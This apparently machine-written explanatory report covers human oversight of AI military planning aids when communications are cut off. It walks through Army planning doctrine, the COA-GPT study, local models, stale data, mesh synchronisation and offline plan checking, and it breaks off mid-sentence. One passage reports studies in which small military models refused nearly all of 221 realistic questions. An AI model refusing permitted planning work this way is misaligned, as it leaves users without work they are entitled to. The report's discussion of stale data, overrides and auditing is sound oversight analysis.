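# Human oversight of AI planning aids when battlefield communications are cut off

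## AI planning aids, military planning and cut-off communications

An AI planning aid is software that drafts, compares, simulates or revises military plans for a human decision-maker. It is a type of AI decision support system (AI-DSS), a class that also includes software for finding targets, sorting intelligence and moving supplies. The planning aid advises an officer, who still chooses the plan, signs the order and is accountable for the result. That officer needs a way to judge whether the software's plan is good.

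Armies want these aids because they save time, but they also expect to fight enemies who jam radios and track headquarters by their transmissions. Many aids depend on a distant server or on fresh data from other units. Many of the ways staff would catch an error, such as calling the developer, asking higher headquarters or looking at a newer photograph, also require communications. When the links are down, a commander and a few staff officers can oversee the aid only with the people, paper and hardware they have beside them.

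### One battalion's plan

The US Army plans using the military decision-making process (MDMP). The Lightning Press' *Military Decision Making Process (MDMP)*, which quotes Army doctrine, describes it as an iterative method for understanding a mission, developing a course of action and producing a plan or order. A course of action is a candidate plan that sets out which units do what, where, when and why.

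The process has seven steps, illustrated below with a battalion from a research scenario. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tested planning software on Operation TigerClaw, in which Task Force 1-12 CAV, a battalion-sized force of tanks and mechanized infantry, must attack across the Thar Thar Wadi and seize an objective named Lion. Their version of the map has a river with four bridges. The example uses their force and terrain, but the staff work is invented.

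The first step is receipt of mission, when the brigade's order arrives and the battalion commander works out how many hours remain before the attack. By an old rule of thumb, the staff may use a third of that time and the companies get the rest. The battalion sends a short warning order at once so that the companies can start fuelling.

Mission analysis comes next. The staff reads the order for the tasks that the brigade has stated and those it has only implied. For example, the order doesn't mention getting the tanks over a bridge, but they have to cross one because Lion is on the far bank. The intelligence officer describes the ground and what the enemy will probably do on it. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, warn that careless preparation here spoils the prediction of the enemy's plan and every manoeuvre based on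 it. The staff also lists its assumptions, including that Bridge Wolf will bear a tank.

In course-of-action development, the staff draws up two or three ways to do the job. For example, one might mass the tanks at a single bridge, while another might split them between two. Each must be feasible in the time and space available, suited to the mission, acceptable in its likely losses, and substantially different from the others.

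The staff then analyses each plan by wargame. The officers talk it through move by move, with one of them playing the enemy, and write down where it fails. Here they find that massing at one bridge leaves a queue of tanks within range of two enemy artillery units. Next, the staff compares the surviving plans by scoring them on criteria such as speed, expected losses and simplicity. The commander approves one, asks for a mixture, or tells the staff to try again. Finally, the staff writes out the approved plan in full as orders, briefs the companies, and hands it to the people who will run the fight.

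Hammel's *The 7-Step Model* describes military planning as a deliberate process that takes a significant amount of time when a staff executes every step. Staffs also lose the skill without practice. The U.S. Army handbook *Military Decision-Making Process* compares the procedure to a crew-served weapon, which takes time and training to master, and says its purpose is to reverse bad planning trends that observers had seen in exercises. A planning aid is attractive because the process is slow, but staffs' lack of practice is a reason to worry about how they would plan if the aid stopped working.

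### Intent and mission command

Early in the process the commander also writes a commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state that guides subordinates when their orders no longer fit. For the TigerClaw battalion it might read, "Open the far bank for the brigade. At the end we hold Lion and at least one bridge that tanks can cross." If Bridge Wolf then collapses under the first tank, the captain there can no longer carry out his order, but he knows its purpose and can look for another bridge without asking anyone.

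Under the doctrine of mission command, a commander gives subordinates the purpose and leaves them to choose the method within the commander's intent. War Room, the Army War College's online journal, quotes the Army's current wording, which describes an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". Subordinates need this freedom because plans go wrong, and the leader on the spot often sees the problem first. The Lightning Press' *Mission Command* lists some examples: the enemy behaves unexpectedly, a route becomes impassable, or units use up supplies faster than forecast. The higher commander's intent sets the limits of this freedom, according to *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*.

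Armies were losing messengers and telephone lines long before they had software, so mission command is already an answer to broken communications. It requires any machine that writes plans to include the purpose of the movements it lists, because the list alone is of little use to the captain at Bridge Wolf.

### What a planning aid does

*Beyond Targeting*, a report by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines an AI-DSS by six functions. It ingests many kinds of data, such as sensor reports, unit positions and weather, into one knowledge base. It generates insights for a particular user, such as a list of the units most likely to run out of ammunition. It lets users build their own displays and reports. It automates steps that follow a decision, such as formatting and sending a short change to an order. It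 shares the knowledge base with other authorized users, and may prioritize what it sends to those with limited bandwidth. It also interfaces with older systems, so that users don't have to retype coordinates into the computer that controls the artillery.

Only the second of these is what most people would call planning. Ingesting, sharing and interfacing all involve exchanging data with other people or machines, and automation usually ends with sending a message. At least half of the definition therefore depends on a working connection of some kind.

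Software that performs these functions can arrive at a plan by different techniques, and the technique matters a good deal to anyone who has to check the result. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one type of military AI does not always apply to another. Planning aids come in at least three types.

A language model trained on large amounts of writing can turn a description of a mission into a written course of action in seconds, and it can take corrections in ordinary English. The text will be fluent whether or not the plan is sound, so a reviewer can learn little about the plan's soundness from how well it reads.

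An optimiser allocates and schedules. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco work through the resupply of ammunition to artillery units as one candidate for an AI-DSS, and its core resembles a textbook problem. Let $x_{ij}$ be the number of pallets that go from depot $i$ to battery $j$, and $c_{ij}$ the cost of moving one, in hours or in risk. With $s_i$ pallets in stock at each depot and a need for $d_j$ at each battery, the software looks for

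$$\min \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j x_{ij} \le s_i, \quad \sum_i x_{ij} \ge d_j, \quad x_{ij} \ge 0.$$

A person can check by hand that a proposed answer respects the stocks and meets the needs, but it is harder to check that it is the cheapest. The weak point is the input data. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the reports from which the Army would take $s_i$ and $d_j$ have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. If the inputs are wrong, even a perfect optimiser will solve the wrong problem. Their harder case is air tasking, a 72-hour cycle in which planners match weapons to hundreds of targets, aircraft to weapons, and crews and tankers to aircraft. The tools they propose for both tasks do not yet exist.

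A simulator plays out a plan against a modelled enemy, as the officers did by hand in the wargame, and counts the losses. It can repeat this hundreds of times. The losses it counts depend on how its designers expect the enemy to behave, and users can easily forget this when they see the results as a bar chart.

Real aids combine the three. Park and colleagues, two of whom work for South Korea's defence ministry and its weapons research agency, concede that secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to assess how mature such systems are.

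### COA-GPT

COA-GPT is the exception, since its designers at the US Army Research Laboratory published the 2024 version in detail, including nearly all of its instructions. It connects a language model to a simulator. The user supplies a mission objective, a description of the terrain with the coordinates of each bridge, and a record of each friendly and hostile unit's type and position. The user can also supply a satellite picture with the forces drawn on it.

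The software adds to this a standing prompt, the block of text that a language model receives before it answers. The prompt sets out the two commands a unit can receive: move to a point and fight whatever is in the way, or engage one particular enemy unit. It also contains only five sentences of doctrine, which name six forms of manoeuvre, four offensive tasks and three defensive ones.

The model produces a course of action with a name, a summary of the strategy and one command for every friendly unit. The template requires the model to explain in the summary why the plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable. The battalion staff described earlier applied the same tests, but here the model assesses its own plan.

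The template contains two errors. Its sample plan, which shows the model what a finished answer looks like, uses a command called "move_unit" that is not on the permitted list. The plan also puts an order with the mechanized infantry's identification number next to an aviation unit. The paper does not include enough information to tell whether either error did any harm, but a person can find both without a network by comparing one line with another.

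The user views the plan as arrows on a map and types what should change, and the model writes a new version. For the experiment, Goecks and Waytowich fixed the wording of two corrections in advance and applied them to every plan. The first told both aviation units to engage the enemy's aviation. The second sent only the scouts to Bridge Bobcat and split the ground force in two, each half against one of the enemy's artillery units. The paper presents these corrections as the commander's intent. In a sense they were, because the prompt that generates the plan has slots for the objective, the terrain and the forces but not for the purpose of the battle, which the user can supply only by correcting the first plan.

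Goecks and Waytowich then tested the plans in a modified version of *StarCraft II*, a commercial strategy game. They generated five plans for each variant of the software and ran each plan ten times. A side gained ten points for each of its units that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost ten each time one of its own units retreated over a bridge or was destroyed. COA-GPT scored higher on average than the earlier AI methods when it worked from text alone and without corrections. With corrections, its scores rose and varied less, and the best variant came within 3.4% of a human expert's mean.

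The result is respectable, but the test was narrow. The enemy moved to fixed positions and stayed there, except for one aircraft on a fixed patrol. The "human feedback" was two scripted sentences, so the test shows that the model can follow a good correction, but not whether an officer under pressure would think of one. COA-GPT also lost more of its own units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this is because each unit received a single order at the start and stuck to it, whereas the human expert could redirect units throughout and had the fewest losses of all. The simulated units were in effect cut off after the first minute, with orders but no statement of the commander's intent.

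The paper lists denied, degraded, intermittent and limited communications among the conditions that commanders must plan for. But the software reached its language model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, through the company's online service, so it could not produce plans without a connection.

By July 2026 COA-GPT had become a testbed, and the Army Research Laboratory took it to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin in California's Mojave Desert. The laboratory's announcement, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), describes an interface that lets leaders at several levels draw on a shared map, which conveys intent better than typed feedback. It also describes a design that lets researchers swap components without rebuilding the whole system. In principle, they could replace an online model with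 a local one that runs on hardware the unit carries. The announcement came out during the exercise and contains no measurements, and no results for COA-GPT from the exercise appear to be public as of October 2026.

Reports on the exercise as a whole are mixed. Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that military officials credited data-sharing technology with cutting by two thirds the time needed to plan missions and inform the troops. It does not give the original time or connect the saving to COA-GPT. Kommersant's *Маневры Армии США с применением дронов и ИИ пошли не по сценарию* (2026), drawing on the *Journal* and *Defense News*, reports that servers overheated in the desert, drones lost their links behind mountain peaks, and digital maps were not always available.

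### Maven, Thunderforge and NGC2

Discussions of military planning software often mention three larger programmes. Maven Smart System, the most widely used of the three, is chiefly a targeting tool. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020, with limited success. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, by 2022 a 20-person team using Maven was doing targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the Iraq war of 2003. Maven had 20,000 active users in 2025, and every US combatant command held licences by early 2026.

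Thunderforge is closer to actual planning. This prototype uses AI agents for planning and wargaming at theatre headquarters, first in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced in March 2025 that the company Scale AI would lead the work. The prototype's progress since then is hard to follow from public sources.

Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, is the Army's replacement for a collection of separate systems for functions such as artillery, logistics and airspace. It has four layers: applications, data, infrastructure and transport. A planning aid would be one application among many and would depend on the other three layers. As Capstone 6 ended, the Army declared NGC2 "ready to scale", while the general whose division had used it there called it "functional but not optimized" (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*).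 The III Armored Corps was receiving a baseline version by September (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). I Corps hopes to have the system across the formation by the end of fiscal 2027, but its commander told reporters in October that the pace depends on resources, and Congress had yet to settle the funding (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). The longer-term goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. Congress's auditors found that the Army had not said which units would get NGC2 in which year, or estimated the cost of the whole effort (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations for Army's Battlefield Network Modernization Effort*).

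### Four ways to lose a link

Soldiers abbreviate the communications problem as DDIL, for denied, degraded, intermittent and limited. Goecks and Waytowich use the four words without defining them. The words describe different situations, though people often confuse them, and the TigerClaw battalion could face any of the four.

Communications are denied when nothing gets through, for example because a jammer swamps every frequency a battalion can use or a shell destroys its only relay. In this report, "cut off" without a qualifier means that communications are denied.

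When communications are degraded, interference forces radios to resend data, a map update that used to take two seconds takes ten minutes, and some messages arrive with pieces missing.

An intermittent link may work very well while it is connected. For example, a command vehicle might lose the network when it drives behind a ridge and regain it on the other side, much as the drones at Fort Irwin lost contact behind the peaks. The staff then has a picture in which some items are a minute old and others an hour old, and the screen may not show which is which.

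Limited communications are steady but carry little data. A long-range radio, for example, might carry text but no imagery. A commander may also impose the limit by allowing the headquarters to transmit for only two minutes each hour, because the enemy is using direction-finders to locate transmitters.

A battalion can be in several of these states at once, with its satellite link denied and its radio only limited. An overheated server can disable the aid even when the links work perfectly, which leaves the staff in much the same position as if it had lost communications.

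### Checking, overriding and auditing

Human oversight of a planning aid consists of at least three separate activities, and losing communications impairs each of them differently.

Checking a plan means testing it against facts, constraints, law and the commander's intent before approving it. Suppose the aid proposes sending the tanks over Bridge Wolf. The staff needs both the plan and information that did not come from it, such as an engineer's report on how much weight the bridge can hold, a map, or a copy of the brigade's order. If the only source for the bridge's strength is the database the aid used, rereading the figure does not test it.

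Overriding the aid means rejecting, changing or withdrawing a plan it produced. Before the orders go out, this takes only a word from the commander and the time to make another plan. Afterwards it is much harder. Suppose scouts find at three in the morning that Wolf is down, and the tanks are already moving. The commander now needs the scouts' news, an alternative plan and a way to reach the companies. With communications denied, there may be no way to reach them, and the captains would have to act on the intent they were given before they left.

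Auditing means reconstructing afterwards what the aid was given, what it produced and what people did with it. An investigator who arrives a week later has working telephones and plenty of time, but she depends on records that someone or something had to save while the battalion was busy with other things. She needs the data as they stood that night, the software version, each draft and edit, and the name of whoever approved the result. If the laptop kept only the final order, she won't be able to tell whether the model chose Bridge Wolf or a captain typed it in.

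## What changes when the planning aid is cut off

When the TigerClaw battalion loses its links, its planning aid can lose the cloud model, fresh data, software updates, the developer's help, and contact with other headquarters. These losses take effect at different speeds, and the staff will notice some much sooner than others. The timings below are rules of thumb.

| Loss | What fails | How soon | Would the user notice? |
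|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud model | Drafting and revising plans | At the next request | Yes, unless the aid switches to a smaller model without a warning |
| Fresh data | Enemy positions, stocks, the state of roads and bridges | Minutes for a moving unit, perhaps days for a bridge | Often not, because the map looks the same |
| Software and model updates | Fixes for known faults, new manuals | As soon as someone elsewhere finds a fault | No |
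| Developer's support and monitoring | Answers to questions, warnings drawn from other users' problems | When something next goes wrong | The staff would miss the answers but not the warnings |
| Higher and neighbouring headquarters | Changes to the mission, boundaries and neighbours' plans | When the brigade next changes its order | The staff would notice the silence but not what they had missed |

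Losing the cloud model is in one way the least dangerous of the five losses, because a staff officer who sees an error message knows she needs another way to plan. It is also the loss engineers know best how to prevent.

### Running the model on the unit's own hardware

COA-GPT, which relied on an online model in 2024, would stop working at the next request. A plan already on the screen would still be usable, but nobody could revise it by typing a correction.

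The remedy is a local model, which the unit copies onto a laptop or vehicle server before it leaves. A language model is a very large file of numbers, and a computer that has the file needs only power and enough memory to run it. With $N$ numbers stored at $b$ bits each, the file takes up roughly

$$M = \frac{N \times b}{8} \text{ bytes.}$$

A model with 20 billion numbers at 16 bits each needs about 40 GB, which is too much for most laptops. Engineers therefore round the numbers off, which is called quantisation. At 4 bits each, the same model needs about 10 GB but loses some accuracy.

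Armed forces have started to approve such software. Spider's Web's *Wpuścili AI do tajnych danych armii. Ma działać nawet pod ostrzałem* (2026) reports that the US Navy has cleared EdgeRunner OS, which runs AI models locally, for data classified up to Secret. TechRadar's *‘Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity’* reports that Palantir has begun deploying shipping containers full of Nvidia hardware as a substitute for distant data centres, which are easy targets for cheap missiles. These containers are more useful to a division than to a battalion that moves every few hours.

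The aid also needs cached data, meaning copies of maps, orders, unit lists and manuals that it saved while the link worked. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch, 2026) describes a system that does this with manuals for Brazilian Air Force image analysts. Beforehand, the software cuts the manuals into overlapping passages and stores each one with its page number. When an analyst asks a question, the software finds the 20 passages closest in meaning, a second model rescores them, and at most five go to the language model, which writes an answer with its sources. The whole system runs on a machine with an 8 GB laptop graphics card.

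Even a planning aid that runs on a local model may stop working a day or a week after the link is lost if the laptop has to renew a login or a licence over the network.

### What a smaller model gives up

The most direct comparison of a local military model with a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) comes from EdgeRunner AI, a company that sells local models. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), who all work for the company, started with gpt-oss-20b, a model OpenAI had released for anyone to download. They trained it further on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites, then put the same questions to their model and to GPT-5, a cloud model that many people regarded as among the best in October 2025.

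The questions came in four sets: 180 on infantry and other combat arms, 446 on battlefield medicine, 142 on cyber operations and 5,000 on general military knowledge. Each model answered each set at three settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much it reasons before answering. EdgeRunner's model did better in three of the twelve comparisons and worse in two. The difference was not statistically significant in the other seven.

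The paper's title claims "parity", which is a generous reading of seven ties. A tie means the test couldn't tell the two models apart, and some of the test sets were too small to show much. On the cyber questions at the medium setting, EdgeRunner's model made 39% more errors than GPT-5, with a standard error of 56 percentage points, and this counted as a tie. So did its 32% more errors on the medical questions at the medium setting, but at the high setting it clearly did worse than GPT-5 on those questions. Another language model graded the answers. The questions are secret, so outsiders can't repeat the test, although US military personnel and civil servants can ask for an audit.

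The larger limitation for this subject is that the test consists of questions whose answers are in official documents. An officer could use a model like this to look up the steps of a river crossing, but the paper doesn't test whether it can choose between two bridges with six hours left and incomplete information about the enemy.

Independent figures suggest that the gap is wider outside military trivia. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiled scores up to August 2025 for models small enough to run on a single top-of-the-line gaming graphics card. These models matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier, but Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because small models are more likely to have been tuned to particular benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, gpt-oss-20b scored 62% and GPT-5 scored 85%. FitzGerald and colleagues found that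 their extra training barely changed the model's general abilities. So it seems that a company can train military facts into a small model fairly cheaply, but the model will still lag behind larger ones in the general reasoning that a new situation demands.

Speed depends on the machine. FitzGerald and colleagues timed the original gpt-oss-20b in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. It wrote 262 tokens a second on a desktop gaming card, 95 on a powerful MacBook Pro and 23 on a light MacBook Air, compared with 155 for GPT-5 over the internet. They put an average answer to a military question at 2,625 tokens, including the reasoning. At those speeds, an answer takes about 10 seconds on the desktop card, 28 on the MacBook Pro and nearly two minutes on the MacBook Air. Two minutes is tolerable for one question, but the delays add up for a staff that wants five courses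 of action and three revisions of each.

Small models can also refuse to answer. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, another EdgeRunner paper, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) asked US Army veterans to write 221 realistic questions that an AI model might treat as unsafe. EdgeRunner 20B, the model from the parity claim, answered 3% of them and refused almost all the rest, much like the OpenAI model it is built on. A second EdgeRunner model, built on a different base, answered 64%. Size was not the main cause, since Google's Gemma 3 27B, which is small enough for a single graphics card, answered 48%, while OpenAI's cloud model GPT 5.2 answered 4%.

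The veterans picked questions likely to provoke a refusal, so the refusal rates don't predict how often a model would refuse during ordinary planning, and EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models refuse too much. Still, a connected staff that meets a refusal can try another model or call the vendor, while a battalion cut off with one model on one laptop has to write that part of the plan itself.

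The Brazilian results are more encouraging but even narrower in scope. Dantas and colleagues gave four image analysts a ten-question multiple-choice test on electromagnetic waves and antennas, with the manual open beside them. The offline system matched the analysts' score of 8 out of 10 and took 7.1 minutes, while the analysts took 26.5 on average. The test shows that a laptop can find information in a manual quickly, but no analyst used the system during it, so it does not show whether analysts would do better with the system than without it.

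### Stale data

A local model keeps producing plans after the link fails, using data that was correct when the battalion received it but may no longer describe the situation. This problem wouldn't arise if the aid stopped working when the link failed.

Suppose a drone reports an enemy company at a crossroads at midnight and the link then fails. If the company can move at speed $v$ in any direction, then after time $t$ it could be anywhere in a circle of area

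$$A(t) = \pi (vt)^2.$$

At 5 km/h, about walking pace, the circle covers about 79 square kilometres after one hour and 2,827 after six, while the map still shows one point at the crossroads. The area becomes 36 times as large because it grows with the square of the time.

The circle is a crude bound. A river with four bridges divides it, vehicles tend to use roads, and the company may have stayed where it was. But 5 km/h is slow for vehicles, and at 20 km/h the circle covers 1,257 square kilometres after the first hour.

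By the same reasoning, a report is reliable only for a limited time. Suppose a plan to mass the tanks at one bridge works as long as the enemy is within 2 km of the marked position. If the enemy can move at 5 km/h, that condition is guaranteed for only 24 minutes. If the staff needs two hours to turn the plan into orders, the commander has to assume that the enemy is still close enough for the plan to work. That may be a sensible assumption, but he should know he is making it.

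Information about friendly units becomes outdated as well. Suppose an artillery battery reported 300 rounds at six in the evening and has fired 60 an hour since. By eleven it has none, but the aid still lists 300, so its resupply plan sends the ammunition to another unit.

Intermittent links make outdated reports harder to spot, because they leave old and new reports side by side. If the aid passes the model a position without the time of the report, the model cannot treat an old report differently from a new one.

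### Synchronising without a cloud

Units that can't reach a distant server may still be able to reach each other. In peer-to-peer synchronisation, each device keeps its own copy of the shared data and swaps changes directly with any other device in range. A scout's tablet can pass a report to a supply truck over Wi-Fi, and the truck can pass it to headquarters when it gets there, even if the scout and headquarters were never in contact.

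ExecutiveBiz's *USMC to Evaluate Ditto Software for Project Dynamis Advanced Networking*, relaying a company announcement of July 2026, reports that the US Marine Corps will evaluate software from a firm called Ditto. The evaluation is part of Project Dynamis, the Marines' effort to modernise command and control. The software connects devices in a mesh over Bluetooth, peer-to-peer Wi-Fi or the radios that troops already use for improvised networks, and it synchronises data without a central server. Tucker (2026), in *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running*, reports Ditto's claim that it can network "whatever transports the customer brings" (a transport is any radio or cable that carries data). The evaluation had not yet happened when it was announced, so how well the software works under jamming is an open question.

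A mesh network carries reports between devices, which partly makes up for the loss of fresh data, but it doesn't supply a model to plan with. The devices also have to transmit, which a commander hiding from direction-finders may forbid. If a ridge or a jammer separates two groups of vehicles, each group will have a consistent shared picture, but the two pictures will increasingly differ.

Suppose at two in the morning the TigerClaw battalion and its neighbour hold identical data, which shows Bridge Wolf and Bridge Bobcat both standing. Then they lose contact. At three, TigerClaw's scouts find Wolf down, so TigerClaw's planning aid reroutes the tanks over Bobcat at five. The neighbour's aid still lists both bridges as intact. Its plan has the tanks using Wolf, as agreed, and it sends the neighbour's fuel trucks over Bobcat, also at five.

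Each plan is sound on the facts its aid was given, so each staff could check its own plan line by line without finding a mistake. The fault appears only when someone compares the two plans, or when the tanks meet the fuel trucks. Different facts are enough to make two copies of the same software plan differently, though different versions or the randomness in how language models write may also do so.

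Reconnecting does not automatically correct the data, because the software has to decide which version of each entry to keep, and the most recently saved version may be wrong. Suppose that at half past three a clerk in the neighbouring battalion tidied the bridge list and saved it again, with Wolf still marked as standing. His entry is now half an hour newer than the scouts' report, so a program that follows the simple rule of keeping the newest save will replace the true entry with the false one on every device in the mesh. The program needs to compare when somebody last saw the bridge, so people have to record those times. Merging the unit's decision logs raises a similar problem.

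### Silence from the brigade

A brigade staff would probably have caught the clash at Bobcat because it sees both battalions' plans, but it can't make that check when the link is cut. In the *TechRadar* interview, Andreas Hellander, whose company Scaleout sells software for distributed military AI, says the advantages of central control include a consistent operational picture and a clear place to approve models and enforce command policy. His product is meant for disconnected use, so he has no obvious reason to overstate those advantages.

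The brigade's orders may also have changed. At four in the morning, the brigade commander might decide that another battalion will take Lion and that TigerClaw should hold the near bank. Without the new order, TigerClaw's aid would go on producing competent plans for the attack. The officers know that they have lost contact with the brigade, but they can't tell from the silence whether their orders have changed.

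The commander's intent fills some of this gap for people. It can do the same for the aid only if someone has entered it, and COA-GPT's initial prompt had no place for the purpose of the battle.

Even a slow link is much better than none. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, recommends that NATO prioritise the ability to send information through backup systems that troops have rehearsed, instead of digitising every existing procedure. A long-range radio that carries only text can send "Wolf down 0300, tanks to Bobcat 0500", and that message would have prevented the collision.

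### Missing fixes and missing support

Connected software keeps changing, even in the field. *5 Major Developments in the Army's Next Generation Command and Control* (Host, 2026) reports that during one NGC2 exercise, the contractor LMI modified an application and deployed it on a secret network within weeks, which usually takes months or longer. A unit that loses its link on the first day of such an exercise keeps running the version it had that day.

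The effect of a cutoff depends on which kind of update the unit misses. A short break makes little difference to general capability. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a model that goes a week without updates loses about a quarter of a point relative to the best models. The best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, so the battalion gave up far more capability by choosing a model it could carry than it will lose in a week offline.

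A planning aid that is cut off can keep a fault that has already been found and fixed elsewhere. Suppose the aid reads bridge weight limits in metric tonnes, but the database for this region lists them in short tons. A bridge listed at 70 can bear only 63.5 tonnes, yet the aid will route a 67-tonne tank across it. A battalion loses its link on Monday, another unit notices the fault on Tuesday, and the developer issues a fix by Wednesday. The battalion still has the fault, and nothing on its screen has changed. Hellander says that a disconnected device in his company's design keeps running its "last approved model". That is a sensible default, but in this example the model was approved before anyone knew about the fault.

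Cached manuals have the same weakness. The Brazilian system discards its saved search results whenever someone uploads a new version of a manual, so that analysts get the latest authorised text. If new versions can't reach the system, analysts will keep getting the old text.

The loss of the developer's monitoring is easier to overlook than the loss of the help desk. A vendor that can see errors from forty units may recognise a pattern that looks like bad luck to any one of them. Kunertova warns that as military AI systems grow more complex, enemy interference becomes difficult to distinguish from ordinary failure. Isolation makes this even harder. If the aid starts to place enemy units in a lake, the cause might be a spoofed sensor, a corrupted file or a bug, and the staff cannot ask whether other units see the same thing.

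Users can make some repairs without a developer. In the Brazilian system, an analyst who marks an answer as bad can add a comment, which the software turns into a standing rule for later answers. Dantas and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who wanted target descriptions as numbered lists and got them within two further exchanges. But a mistaken comment would presumably become a rule just as easily, and after a month offline, two units could have aids with different rules as well as different facts.

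### Who controls a deployed model

When communications are cut off, the developer can't help. But armed forces also worry that a developer with too much access might change or switch off a model in the middle of an operation. In 2026 this worry reached the American courts.

The dispute was between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Department then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the letter about the designation arrived on March 4 and that the company would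 challenge the designation in court.

In April, Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington that once the Pentagon has deployed Claude, the company no longer has access to the model or a "kill switch" for it (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*). It also said that it has no visibility into the deployed model and that the Pentagon can test models before deployment (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic*).

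The court in Washington ruled for the Department on September 25, by two votes to one. The majority found that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work that the Department considers authorised (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). It also cited Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into the model. A judge in California had ruled for Anthropic over the summer, finding that the Department had illegally punished the company for its criticism. Both rulings can stand because, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its court papers, the Department made two designations under different statutes. The government was expected to appeal the California ruling, and Anthropic says it is considering further review of the Washington one.

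Whether Anthropic can reach a deployed model and change it is a separate question from what the Department could reasonably fear. The public mostly has to rely on Anthropic's word for the technical answer, and Anthropic is a party to the case. But its claim and the majority's reasoning don't really conflict, because a developer can shape a model before delivery without being able to change it afterward. The file the customer receives already contains the developer's decisions about what the model will and won't do. The developer can change the model after that only if it has some route to the machine.

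Once the link is cut, the vendor can no longer disable the model on the battalion's laptop, change its behaviour between drafts of a plan, or read what the staff type. Anything the vendor trained into it beforehand remains, including the refusals that FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues measured, and a built-in expiry date would still take effect. A force that worries about such restrictions has to look for them before the unit deploys.

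The same loss of communications blocks the fix for the bridge weights, the warning from the other forty units and any recall of a faulty version. It also weakens the armed force's own control. The September ruling lets the Department continue to remove Claude from its systems, but if a headquarters ordered its units to stop using a local model, a battalion without communications would keep using it, unaware of the order.

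When the link returns, the battalion has to decide how much of that outside control to restore, and when. Installing every waiting update at once would fix the bridge weights, but a few hours before an attack it might also replace a model whose usual mistakes the staff has learned to spot with one that nobody in the headquarters has used.

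## Checking a plan with only local means

With its links down, the TigerClaw staff has only a laptop, a map, the brigade's last order and the officers in the command vehicle to help it check the aid's plans. These checks can catch many errors, but each catches only certain kinds.

A plan can be wrong about the facts, for example by sending the tanks over Bridge Wolf when Wolf is down. It can also be impossible even when its facts are right, for example if the tanks would run out of fuel 10 km short of Lion. It can break an order or the law by routing a company through the neighbour's sector or directing artillery fire at a clinic. A plan that avoids these faults still misses the commander's intent if it captures Lion but leaves no bridge that the brigade's tanks can cross.

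| Kind of error | Checks that work offline | What can get past them |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Age and source labels; a source that the aid didn't use | A recent report that is wrong |
| Physical feasibility | Constraint checker, formal validator, simulation | Bad input data, or a limit that nobody wrote down |
| Orders and law | Rule checker for boundaries, times and protected sites; an officer's judgement | An order that changed after the link failed |
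| Commander's intent | Second plan, human red team | An enemy move that nobody imagined |

There is little public evidence on which errors planning aids make most often. *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (Schroder, Raskin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a commercial platform, Palantir's AIP, adapted to draft courses of action for a battalion, on scenarios written by senior military professionals. The adapted platform showed potential in some scenarios, but it also misinterpreted data, handled map graphics poorly and gave inconsistent outputs. Staff can easily catch the inconsistency by making the same request twice and comparing the answers. Any difference shows them which parts of the plan to check, but not which answer is right.

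### Facts and arithmetic

The easiest way to check a fact is to read a label that shows who reported it and when somebody last saw what it describes. If the staff sets a time limit for each type of report, a simple program can flag every line of a plan that depends on a report older than its limit. The program can't check whether the report was right in the first place, so the staff needs a scout, an engineer's notes or a paper map for that.

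Missing facts are harder to notice than old ones. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe an aid that has to arrange a strike with four cruise missiles. It finds two pilots and two available F-35s that can each carry two of the missiles. But the missile requires a special qualification, and unless the pilots' records are in the database, someone has to call the squadron, which a cut-off staff can't do. If the software treats a blank entry as a yes, it will approve a mission that the pilots may not be qualified to fly. A checker therefore needs a third answer besides yes and no, "unknown", which sends the question to a person.

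A constraint checker compares the plan's numbers with fixed limits on things like fuel, range, time and ammunition. Suppose the plan allows 60 vehicles ten minutes to cross Bridge Bobcat. With 50 metres between vehicles, the column is about 3 km long, and at 10 km/h it takes

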